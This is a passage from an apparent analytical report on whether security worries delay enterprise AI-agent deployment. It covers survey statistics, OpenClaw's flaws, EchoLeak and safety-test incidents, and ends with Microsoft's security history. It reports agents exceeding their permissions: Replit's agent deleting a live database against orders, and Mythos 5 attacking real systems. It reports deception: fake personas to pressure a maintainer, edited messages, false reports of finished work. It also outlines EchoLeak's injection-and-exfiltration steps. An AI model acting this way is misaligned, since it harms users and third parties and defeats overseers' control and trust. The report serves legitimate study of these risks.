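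Survey answers can establish a delay only if the question was about actual projects. *The State of AI Friction* (Steffen, 2026) reports a survey in which Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), an IT research firm, asked such a question for Protegrity, which sells data protection. *Security chiefs hit brakes on risky agentic AI roll-out* (Mitchell, 2026) describes another survey that included one, commissioned by Apono, which sells access controls.

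Ponemon asked only companies with no plans to adopt agents for their reasons. It did not ask the 43% that intended to adopt them later, which are the companies that might have been delaying. Security Management's *From Data Theft to Security Control Doubts* confuses the two groups by putting Ponemon's results under the heading "Risk Management Concerns Are Delaying Deployment".

Other widely reported surveys covered related matters. EMA, this time for Cequence Security, asked whether agents had gone beyond their intended scope (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). The news site VentureBeat asked whether agents may change live systems without human review (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). Vanson Bourne, a polling firm, asked about controls on AI in general (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls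 need to work better*). *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) covers Flashpoint's survey of security teams, and *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (Palmer, 2026) covers Splunk's survey of IT staff.

In the table, quotation marks show the pollster's exact words.

| Sponsor | Respondents | Question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
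| Protegrity | 152 IT and security leaders, April 2026 | Whether they agreed that security or compliance reviews had held up AI projects before production | 82.9% agree | Steffen |
| Apono | 250 senior security professionals, December 2025 | How security and data concerns had affected agent projects | 77% moderate slowdowns or extra scrutiny; 21% significant delays or reduced scope | Mitchell |
| OpenText | 1,878 IT and security staff, November 2025 | "If no plans to adopt Agentic AI, why?" (two answers each) | 43% of the 19% with no plans: lack of risk and security controls | Ponemon Institute |
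| Cequence Security | 202 technology and security leaders | Whether an agent had acted outside its intended scope | 65% yes | Mascellino |
| VentureBeat | 140 readers and panel members, August 2026 | Whether automated tests alone may approve changes to live systems | 56% of companies with agents allow it or plan to within a year; 75% in July | Plumb |
| Apparently the consultancy Avanade | 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million | Whether their company needs a better way to approve, monitor and control AI | 87% yes | Pogorelec |
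| Flashpoint | Security teams (number not given) | Whether they use agents for cyber defence | 25% in active use, 20% in a pilot, 35% considering it, 20% no plans | Palmer |
| Splunk | 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff | Whether anyone clearly owns the monitoring of AI | 38% no | Palmer |

Flashpoint's 25% is the share of security teams that use agents for active defence, a demanding job in which an agent may block network addresses on its own. It is not the share that have deployed any AI.

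The 65% in EMA's survey for Cequence combines the 29% who reported a measurable impact on their organisation and the 36% who reported a near miss that somebody caught in time, according to TechInformed. An agent can go out of scope because a stranger hijacked it, because it misbehaved on its own, or because somebody set its permissions carelessly. Only the first two are problems that nobody can fully fix.

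### What companies mean by a delay

Of the 152 organisations in the Protegrity survey, 126 reported that reviews had delayed AI projects, and EMA asked those 126 how long the delays lasted:

| Length of delay | Share of the 126 |
|---|---|
| Days | 4.8% |
| Weeks | 28.6% |
| 1–3 months | 37.3% |
| 4–6 months | 22.2% |
| 7–12 months | 4.8% |
| More than 12 months | 2.4% |

About 55% of the whole sample had a delay of a month or more, and about 24% had one of four months or more. Steffen mistakenly writes that AI projects face a "66.7% probability of month-plus delays". Among organisations that reported a delay, 66.7% had one of a month or more. Because the survey counts organisations rather than projects, a company with 40 projects, one of which waited six weeks, counts the same as a company where every project waited.

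A review takes time even when it finds nothing wrong. If a security team needs six weeks to examine any new system, it will delay a safe agent by six weeks, and solving prompt injection wouldn't shorten that delay. The survey doesn't distinguish this kind of delay from one in which the reviewers found a weakness that nobody could fix. Prompt injection may well have lengthened some reviews, since 44.1% of respondents were worried about it, though more were worried about data leaks by agents (62.5%) and regulatory compliance (48.7%). The question also covered AI projects of every kind, and only 20.4% of the organisations said they were at the stage of deploying autonomous agents.

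In EMA's survey, 42.8% of respondents said they had frequently deployed agents in a "diminished" state because of security concerns, and 38.8% said they had done so occasionally. These figures are probably too high, because a company that had deployed agents without restricting them but had slow security reviews had no accurate answer to choose. The only other options were "Rarely; our security review process is highly streamlined" and that the company had not yet tried to deploy agents with access to its systems.

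Apono's headline figure of 98% has a similar problem. It adds together companies that slowed down, companies that added a review step and companies that reduced an agent's scope. Even the 21% in the more serious group may have reduced the scope and launched on time. (All 250 respondents also agreed that attacks on agents would be more damaging than traditional cyberattacks. It is hard to get 250 professionals to agree on anything, so the question was probably not much of a test.)

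The best evidence that security concerns stop deployments altogether comes from EMA's survey for Cequence. About 30% of agent pilots had been paused indefinitely or discontinued, and security concerns were a major factor in 48.5% of those cases, or about 15% of all pilots. Other causes may have contributed to many of these decisions, since a risky pilot is easier to cancel if it is also not useful. Company-wide pauses are much rarer. In the Protegrity survey, only two of 152 organisations described their AI work as paused over risk or compliance.

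Surveys by other sponsors also reported delays. In Okta's *Survey* (2026), 69% of 150 decision-makers said security concerns were slowing their adoption of agents. Salt Security (2026) found that almost half of organisations had delayed AI deployments over the security of APIs, the connections between programs. AvePoint (2026) reported an average delay to AI deployments of six months. The share reporting delays ranges from under half to 98% across the surveys, and much of that spread must come from what each pollster counted as a delay. Wording also affects the results of Frontegg's survey, where far fewer respondents reported frequent blocked launches than reported any.

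### Security beside cost, integration and unclear returns

Whether security comes first depends heavily on the list of obstacles. The table sets Ponemon's list, which only companies with no plans for agents answered, beside EMA's list of bottlenecks for AI projects in general. (EMA published most of its results as shares of all mentions, converted here into shares of respondents.)

| Obstacle | Ponemon, for OpenText | EMA, for Protegrity |
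|---|---|---|
| Security controls or reviews | 43% | 55% |
| Securing sensitive data | not offered | 47% |
| Cost | 32% | 47% |
| Audit and compliance | not offered | 41% |
| Complex integration | 38% | not offered |
| Approvals for access to data | not offered | 35% |
| Data quality | 33% | not offered |
| Lack of expertise or training | 26% | 28% |
| Unclear business value | 28% | not offered |
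| Poor fit with business processes | not offered | 22% |
| Inaccurate results | not offered | not offered |

Four of EMA's seven options concern security, compliance or access to data. Respondents who ticked boxes at random would have given those four about 57% of all mentions, and actual respondents gave them 65%. These options were therefore chosen somewhat more often than chance would predict, but most of their apparent dominance comes from the makeup of the list. *Enterprise AI deployments slowed by security reviews* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Steffen later called security, governance and compliance "the primary barriers" to getting AI into production. His survey could hardly have produced a different result, because respondents had no way to answer that the AI made too many mistakes or didn't pay for itself.

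Ponemon's list is fairer, and security still came first. But security led integration by only five percentage points among roughly 357 people, which could easily be chance. Those who chose security were only about 8% of everyone Ponemon surveyed (43% of 19%).

Accuracy is missing from both lists, and it probably matters a lot. When Ponemon asked companies why they had no plans for generative AI, 52% chose concerns about accuracy, bias and misinformation. That list had no option for security, however, so respondents never had to choose between accuracy and security. One of Flashpoint's respondents worried that "an agent that's confidently wrong is worse than one that's slow". The survey by Pan and colleagues did offer technical performance as an option, and more than twice as many practitioners put it first as chose compliance and trust. But those practitioners build agents, and people who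 work in network security may see a different obstacle.

In Vanson Bourne's survey of business managers, 36% put security, governance or regulation among the biggest barriers to their company becoming a leader in AI.

### Was VentureBeat's fall chance?

VentureBeat's figure fell from 75% to 56% in one month. Results from small surveys often vary by chance, which may explain the fall.

The August survey had 140 respondents. The 56% leaves out the 16% whose companies deploy no agents, so it rests on about 118 people. Suppose that the July figure rests on 118 as well. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would typically vary by luck, is

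√(0.75 × 0.25 / 118 + 0.56 × 0.44 / 118) ≈ 0.061

The 19-point fall is about 3.1 times its standard error. If nothing had changed, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 500 surveys. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 31 points, so the true fall could be much smaller than 19 points. The size of the July sample is assumed, but the result would remain statistically significant at the conventional level unless that sample had 25 people or fewer.

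But July may have been an unusual month. In June, two-thirds of 157 enterprises allowed unreviewed changes or were building toward them, according to VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026). If June's figure has the same base as August's, the fall over two months is 11 points, or about 1.9 standard errors, and luck would produce a gap that large roughly once in 16 tries. (If June's figure covers all respondents, the matching August figure is 47%, and the fall is about 20 points.)

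The calculation also assumes that VentureBeat drew both samples at random from the same population, but different readers and panel members chose to answer each month. The share of respondents who make final purchasing decisions rose from 44% in July to 53% in August, which might seem to explain the fall.

It can't, because decision-makers were the more permissive group. In July 88% of them allowed or planned unreviewed changes. For the total to come out at 75%, the figure for everyone else must have been about 65%. Applying August's mix to July's answers gives

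0.53 × 88% + 0.47 × 65% ≈ 77%

The change in job titles should have raised the result by two points. Plumb also reports that the figure for decision-makers alone fell from 88% to 61%.

The samples could also differ in ways other than job title. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of adventurous companies and 40% of cautious ones would answer yes. If adventurous companies made up 70% of July's sample and 32% of August's, the total would fall from 75% to 56% even if no company changed its mind.

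The share of surveyed companies using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% between July and August. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* reports that the share that fully trusted automated evaluation nearly tripled from June to July. Large companies rarely change their tools or opinions that fast, so the most likely explanation is that different kinds of companies answered each month. This probably also accounts for part of the fall in unreviewed changes.

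If the whole fall is real, more companies want a person to approve what their agents do, but none of the figures implies that they postponed buying agents.

### Who pays and who answers

Survey sponsors often report that the main obstacle is the problem their own products address. Salt Security, which sells API security, found delays over API security, and AvePoint, which sells data governance, attributed the six-month delays it found to data governance. Protegrity asked respondents how valuable they would find "AI-ready data without roadblocks", a phrase close to its own sales pitch, and 91.5% answered very or extremely valuable. The answers may still be accurate, but sponsors choose the questions and decide which results to publicise.

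Wording can also push results the other way. *Enterprise AI Agent Adoption Hinges on Guardrails, Caylent Finds* (Millares, 2026) reports that 98% of enterprise leaders would let agents change live systems by themselves if the right safeguards were in place. That is far above VentureBeat's 56%, but the condition makes it easy to agree, since anyone who thinks a deployment is too dangerous can say that its safeguards aren't the right ones.

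Survey respondents may not know what is happening elsewhere in their company. When Ponemon asked whether organisations had tools to investigate AI-related threats such as prompt injection, 65% of supervisors and executives said yes, compared with 35% of staff and technicians. In EMA's survey for Cequence, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% gave agents the minimum access for their task. In the same survey, 47% had no reliable list of their agents, so their answers about what those agents had done were partly guesses. Ponemon approached 56,779 people and used answers from 1,878 (3.3%), and people who are worried about AI may be more willing to answer questions about its risks.

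Statistical offices such as Eurostat and the US Census Bureau avoid some of these problems by surveying random samples of all businesses, but they mainly measure whether a business uses AI, which doesn't show whether a security review delayed an agent. The AI figures that vendors quote often come from commissioned surveys too. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) cites a survey of European businesses, paid for by Amazon's cloud division AWS, which found that more than half use AI but only 24% have a documented approach to using it responsibly.

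When a company says security concerns have postponed an AI project, some of its employees may already be using similar tools without permission. AWS also interviewed 154 executives and found that some teams stop asking for approval when they have to wait a month to run a two-week experiment. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 31% reported unapproved tools in use.

Customers also keep buying agents despite their worries. In the Protegrity survey, 88% planned to raise their budget for agents by at least 10% over the next year. Their worries may still be sincere, because a company can reasonably want a risky product and pay for protection as well. In Vanson Bourne's survey, 87% thought that AI projects needed faster authorisation, and 91% of that group also thought that controls should be more effective. But these surveys give a vendor little reason to hold back an agent until prompt injection is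 solved. The vendor has more reason to add approval settings and access limits, which might get the agent through a customer's review sooner.

### What governments advise buyers to do

On May 1, 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) released *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* with the US National Security Agency and their counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It was the five countries' first joint security guidance specifically on agents (Crowell, *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance*, 2026).

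The agencies advise companies not to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to start with low-risk tasks, according to TechInformed. They say companies should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly until security practices and testing mature. TinyFish quotes them as recommending "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". Companies that follow this advice can start using agents before the safety problems are solved, but would restrict the agents and postpone the riskier uses.

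Many companies were already doing part of this before the guidance came out. In April, 27% of the organisations in the Protegrity survey required a person to approve every action, and another 49% let agents act only within limits approved in advance. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, found that people check 69% of the decisions that agents make. Among VentureBeat's respondents at companies with agents, the share who expected to keep human approval rose from 20% in July to 42% in August. This rise came after the guidance, but the samples are too unstable to show that the guidance caused it.

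Companies seem to have done much less about access and containment. EMA's survey for Cequence, published in August, found that two-thirds did not limit agents to the minimum access they needed. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* reports that 14% let agents connect without restriction to outside tools and data through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. When an agent went out of scope, 54.5% needed hours and manual work to contain it, and a hijacked agent can send many emails in an hour. Yet 46% were already scaling agents across several departments. Some may have started with low-risk tasks, as the agencies advise, but many had expanded before they could reliably stop an agent that went wrong.

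## Deployed agents: usage and the response to incidents

Usage logs are better evidence of how much people trust their agents than surveys are. The most complete public logs come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which runs commands and edits files on a developer's computer. As users gain experience, they approve fewer of its actions individually but interrupt it more often.

### What experienced users stop checking

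Claude Code originally asked for approval before running a command or changing a file, unless the user switched this off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared beginners with experienced users. According to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time, and people with 750 or more did so over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for beginners.

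Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes the interruptions as a response to something unusual in the agent's work. Part of the rise in interruptions is probably mechanical, though, because a user who approves each command can stop the agent by refusing one, without interrupting it. An interruption also can't prevent damage the agent has already done, such as deleting a folder.

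The Greek Courier (2026), a blog that reposted the study's text, includes Anthropic's caveat that some users may just be adjusting a default setting to their taste. The figures for experienced users also exclude anyone who quit early. The approval figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day and was an enthusiast. A developer whose agent wrecked a project in the first week may well have quit before reaching that number.

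By the summer, supervision was looser still. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with approvals switched off altogether. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls that setting "unsafe in most situations". (The option that turns it on has the word "dangerously" in its name, so most of these people had presumably seen a warning.)

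A 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore paid for an experiment in which 1,053 professional testers worked on a coding task and, partway through, saw a request to approve a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The share of testers who refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is what one would expect if people had stopped reading them. Real developers are probably more careful, since the testers had nothing of their own to lose.

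Anthropic concluded that asking users for approval less often would be safer. On August 14, 2026 it began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode the classifier reviews each action, and the user hears about it only if something goes wrong. Action without approval is the last of the release steps, and Anthropic took it 15 days after disclosing that its models had broken into three other organisations' systems during tests. Those incidents evidently didn't delay the change, though Anthropic could fairly reply that the classifier guards against such behaviour.

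It also commissioned a prompt injection test from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs. The test ran 72 scenarios ten times each, using attacks that didn't adapt to the models being tested. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.8% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the nearest equivalent mode of Codex. If the sample is counted as 72 scenarios rather than 720 attempts, the true success rate against Claude could be as high as 4%, even for attacks that don't adapt.

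None of this seems to have deterred developers. Anthropic found in a separate study that the share of GitHub projects with signs of a coding agent had more than doubled since late 2025.

### OpenClaw spreads first and hardens later

Peter Steinberger, a programmer, started the agent OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025 and published the code, so no vendor had to decide whether it was safe enough to launch. OpenClaw connects a language model of the user's choice to their files, command line and messaging apps, so they can give their computer tasks by messaging it.

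Willison (2026) noted that OpenClaw had 196,000 stars by February 15, less than three months after its first line of code. Stars are bookmarks on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) calls OpenClaw the fastest-growing project in the site's history and reports about 388,000 stars on August 26.

OpenClaw's weaknesses became public while its use was spreading. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) calls agents of this type "insecure by default" because they read content from strangers, keep acting without being told to, accept add-ons, and often have access to passwords and private files. The paper describes four kinds of risk: prompt injection, the agent's own mistakes, malicious add-ons, and ordinary security holes.

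OpenClaw had security problems almost at once. BestHub's *How OpenClaw Overtook React as GitHub’s Fastest‑Growing Project* reports that researchers found 341 malicious add-ons, about 11% of those in the project's marketplace, that were meant to steal passwords and cryptocurrency. BestHub's *When OpenClaw Overtook React* describes a flaw, CVE-2026-25253, that let an attacker take over the whole program. It also reports that security scans found more than 30,000 copies exposed to the internet, many with no login. ClawBeat's *Why Everyone Stopped Talking About OpenClaw?* (2026), an automated summary of a blog post, puts the number of exposed copies at 135,000. These are all secondary accounts, so the scale of the problems is uncertain.

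These were fixable bugs. According to Clawdbot, an OpenClaw fan site, the maintainers patched the take-over flaw within six hours of its discovery, but it affected an estimated 12,000 users who had switched off automatic updates. The exact figures may be wrong, but the maintainers, unlike the vendor of a hosted agent, can't update every copy themselves.

### Two weeks with six agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) looked for failures caused more by an agent's behaviour than by flaws in the code. They ran six OpenClaw agents on isolated machines, four using Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them email accounts, persistent memory and unrestricted command-line access. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers talked to the agents by email and on Discord. Some behaved like ordinary users, and others tried to make the agents fail.

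The agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, including people impersonating an owner. They also gave away private information and got caught in loops that wasted computing resources. One agent was supposed to keep a secret but had no tool for deleting the email that contained it, so it disabled its entire email program without properly checking that the secret was gone. Several agents reported that they had finished a job when the files showed they hadn't.

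The study documents eleven cases like these and five in which the agents mostly resisted, for instance by refusing to help forge an email. It wasn't designed to estimate how often agents fail, and a careful owner would have given the agents less access.

The agents also usually waited for a person to tell them what to do next. OpenClaw wakes an agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs doing, but scheduled tasks often failed to run. Both limitations probably reduced the damage. If so, a more reliable version of OpenClaw could be more dangerous even without new security flaws.

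### Bans, and what happened to adoption

Some employers banned OpenClaw, according to ClawBeat's summary. Clawdbot, a fan site, says that China's industry ministry banned OpenClaw from government systems and that Russia followed, but a fan site is a poor source for what governments did. The site also claims, without giving figures, that the bans attracted users.

The bans and the bad publicity didn't stop the project from growing. BestHub counted 254,000 stars about four months after the project began, when the add-ons and the take-over flaw were already public. The project had gained another 134,000 by late August, but the total was only a little above 390,000 in October, so interest had levelled off. Star counts don't measure how many people stopped using it, because hardly anyone removes a star. According to the blog post that ClawBeat summarises, interest fell because of security, but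 also because of high running costs, unstable code and easier products from large companies.

Those companies treated OpenClaw as proof of demand. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February, and OpenAI now sponsors the foundation that runs the project. On September 8 Meta launched Muse, a personal agent for jobs such as planning trips and tracking expenses. According to ClawBeat's *Meta's AI agent Muse draws 500,000 users in a week* (2026), Meta acknowledged that OpenClaw had heavily inspired Muse. Muse's 500,000 users sent two million prompts in its first week, about four each, so many of them were probably just trying it out.

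OpenClaw became more restrictive as the project sought business customers. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) lists security among the September changes, about nine months after the first release. ClawBeat's summary says the newer versions run the agent in an isolated container and can hold actions for approval. By late November, its chief architect was talking about winning over large companies, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw at one* (2026). The project added these restrictions, which a cautious vendor might have imposed at launch, once there were buyers who wanted them.

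### EchoLeak and the deleted database

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's mail and documents. They later named the flaw EchoLeak. The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email that contains instructions for Copilot. The employee doesn't have to open it. When she next asks Copilot about a related subject, it retrieves the email together with internal files, follows the instructions, and puts confidential text into the web address of an image. Her browser then tries to load the image, which sends the text to the attacker.

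Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May and announced the fix in June, saying no customers had been affected. Copilot stayed on sale during the five months before the announcement. The fix blocked this particular way of extracting data, but Copilot still reads email from strangers.

Replit's commercial agent, which builds and runs software, failed in a different way in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was using it to build an application and had told it to change nothing without permission. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and recovered it.

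No attacker was involved, so this was misalignment or perhaps what DeepMind calls a mistake. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised publicly. The product again stayed on sale, and within days the company began separating customers' development databases from their live ones and promised a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

Both companies used conventional engineering to limit the damage a failure could do, but neither could promise that its agent would in future ignore a stranger's instructions or obey its user. Replit's restriction is more general, because it protects a live database regardless of why the agent misbehaves. It was also standard practice long before agents existed, so it is hard to argue that Replit could have adopted it only after an incident.

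### The UK test and what Anthropic did next

In July 2026, agents under test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten runs, an agent went outside the exercise, and these agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

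In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer who had to approve it. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) went out of bounds, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because AISI had set up some of the tasks wrongly, so that the agent's instructions seemed to leave no legitimate solution. The runs also weren't independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Still, the agent sometimes went out of bounds even when it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

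AISI stopped the runs within an hour of noticing. Anthropic's first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), said a broader conversation was needed on "how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents". By October the company was blunter, and its *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI replayed the scenario and reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that Mythos 5 attacked just as often when told its target was a real, unrelated person. Newer Claude models attacked less but more often said that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how they would act if they believed the situation was real.

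Anthropic's view of its own incidents changed in the same direction. On July 30, it had described the break-ins during its tests as closer to operational failures, because a contractor's test environment was mistakenly open to the internet and Claude kept referring to what it found as a simulation. After a longer investigation, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the models had explained away good evidence that the systems were real. In the case that most worried the company, Mythos 5 published a malicious package to the main public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password from one of them to break into a security company's database.

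Anthropic then built a simulated exercise that could not be solved within the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, though only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The filters on Claude Fable 5, the version for general sale, would have blocked all three of the break-ins that Anthropic studied in depth, and auto mode's classifier would have blocked two of them.

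Anthropic paused several things, but its models stayed available and new ones kept coming:

| 2026 | Incident or response | Release |
|---|---|---|
| July 30 | Anthropic discloses three break-ins | |
| August 4 | AISI discloses its incident | |
| August 14 | | Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code |
| August 31 | Anthropic describes its pauses in testing and training | |
| Late October | | Auto mode becomes the default in most Claude apps |
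| November 9 | | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |

In August, iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that Anthropic offered Mythos 5 by invitation only, as it had Mythos Preview. In November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research could apply for access to Mythos 5.2. Access to the less restricted model had, if anything, become easier.

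Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two pauses. The company stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models until it had new rules for the testers, and it stopped some of the riskier training for several weeks. Either pause could have delayed a later model, but Anthropic doesn't say whether either did.

The same post mentions an earlier pause that did affect products. In the spring of 2026, before anyone had discovered these incidents, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before going back to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Customers almost certainly got some features weeks or months late. Nobody outside the company could have noticed the delay, because Anthropic had never announced those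 features. However, the pause was mainly meant to protect the company's own systems, including from its own agents, and had little to do with whether a stranger's email could hijack a customer's Claude.

### The European Commission's powers

The summer's incidents may yet have legal consequences. Foo of Reuters reported on July 31 that the European Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the companies handed over documents voluntarily, but that the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic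 replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, the Commission can demand documents and access to models, require a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* adds that the Commission can restrict a model's sale in the EU. The Commission could use that power to postpone a release even if the company wanted to go ahead, but it has not done so against either company over these incidents.

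The Act exempts research, and some lawyers think it therefore doesn't cover the break-ins, which happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the break-ins could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Either way, the investigations would be about how the companies contain and test their models, and a hijacked shopping agent raises other questions.

The EU has postponed a different set of duties, those for "high-risk" AI systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that rules for systems used in fields such as employment and education now apply from December 2, 2027, and rules for AI built into regulated products from August 2, 2028. Most of these duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. An agent that screens job applicants would probably fall under the first group, so its vendor has 16 more months before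 those requirements can delay a sale. National Law Review cautions against reading the change as a general pause, and the duties on general-purpose models started on time.

### Which incidents become public

An incident can be reported only if someone notices it. AISI noticed its incident because the agent used Tor, a network for hiding the origin of internet traffic, which set off a general security alarm. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. In August it found a fourth, from a test in January, among transcripts that the first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The fourth incident, a break-in, had gone unnoticed for seven months even though Anthropic had complete records and strong reasons to check them. An employee whose assistant leaks a file through an invisible image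 is much less likely to find out.

What the public hears about an incident depends on who was affected and who wants to talk. Lemkin had a large audience, and Replit's chief executive answered him within days, whereas a customer with no audience might have heard only from the support desk. Security researchers usually publish a flaw after the vendor has fixed it, as Aim Security did, so published flaws are more likely to have been fixed than unpublished ones.

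The number of public incidents is a bad measure of how safe an agent is. Suppose attackers hijack one agent 1,000 times a year, users notice 10 of the hijackings, and one becomes public. Attackers hijack a second agent only 20 times, but its vendor keeps good logs, so users notice 10 of the hijackings, and five become public. The second agent has five times as many public incidents, although it was hijacked a fiftieth as often.

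Like the AI Agent Index, a list of incidents involving customers also leaves out any agent that a company never released.

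## How other software markets handled lasting security gaps

Companies sold Windows, cloud computing, Adobe Flash and American payment cards for years with security weaknesses that everyone in the industry knew about. Driverless cars still make mistakes that their engineers have already tried to fix. The vendors mostly kept selling, and when they changed course, it was usually because customers, platform owners, card networks or a regulator forced them to.

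### Two months without new Windows code

In 2001, Windows still had buffer overflows, a type of bug that engineers had understood for more than a decade. In a buffer overflow, a program copies more data into a section of memory than it can hold, and an attacker can use the excess to run their own code. The Code Red worm used one in Microsoft's web server in July 2001 and infected about 359,000 machines in under 14 hours, although Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier. Another worm, Nimda, followed in September, and the research firm Gartner advised companies hit by both worms to consider rival web servers. Then researchers found a serious hole in Windows XP, which had been on sale for two months. Route Fifty's *When software development produces a lemon, make lemonade* (2014) attributes Microsoft's response to customers' growing dissatisfaction with such failures.

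In January 2002 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, told all employees that security now came first. He had recently read *Writing Secure Code*, a book by two Microsoft engineers, according to Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of trustworthy computing* (2022). In February the Windows division stopped writing new code for its next server system, expecting the halt to last one month (Cherry, 2002, *Security Coding Halt, New Hires*). Its engineers instead took security classes and searched the existing code for flaws.

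In an email to customers that July, preserved on the KCLUG mailing list, Gates wrote that more than 8,500 engineers had stopped their normal work for nearly twice the planned 30 days, at a cost of over $100 million. That is roughly $6,000 per engineer per month, so the figure probably covers little more than their pay and leaves out any sales Microsoft lost by shipping later. It was also small compared with Microsoft's annual revenue of about $28 billion.

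The halt delayed Microsoft's server system. According to an eWeek timeline, Microsoft postponed the system in March 2002 and released it as Windows Server 2003 in April 2003. The review took about two months of that time, and outsiders can't tell how much of the rest was spent on repairs. Meanwhile, Microsoft kept selling Windows XP, much as Anthropic kept selling its agents while it paused most new features in the spring of 2026.

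Windows Server 2003 was clearly more secure than its predecessor. Microsoft counted nine "critical" or "important" security bulletins in its first 320 days, compared with 40 for Windows 2000 Server. Microsoft decides for itself what deserves a bulletin, but it would have had trouble hiding a difference that large. The security review came late, however. Redmond Channel Partner's *Managing Expectations on Trustworthy Computing* (2003) points out that development had been under way for two years, so engineers were checking code they had written before security was a priority. In August 2003, the Blaster worm spread through a flaw that Windows Server 2003 also had. That October, Fisher's *Microsoft to Tweak Trustworthy* (2003) called the results mixed.

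Microsoft's lasting change was to its development process, which it formalised in 2004. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes how engineers list likely attacks while designing a product, scan the code automatically as they write it, and test its security before release.

An agent vendor could copy parts of Microsoft's security push. A code review would find the ordinary bugs in an agent, such as the folder permissions that Google's Antigravity got wrong. But 8,500 engineers could read every line of an agent's code without finding prompt injection, because the weakness is in how the model reads text. The change to default settings carries over best. According to Fisher, Microsoft gave up some convenience by shipping Windows and other products with more restrictive defaults, and that protects customers from flaws nobody has found yet.

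### Cloud customers who worried and bought anyway

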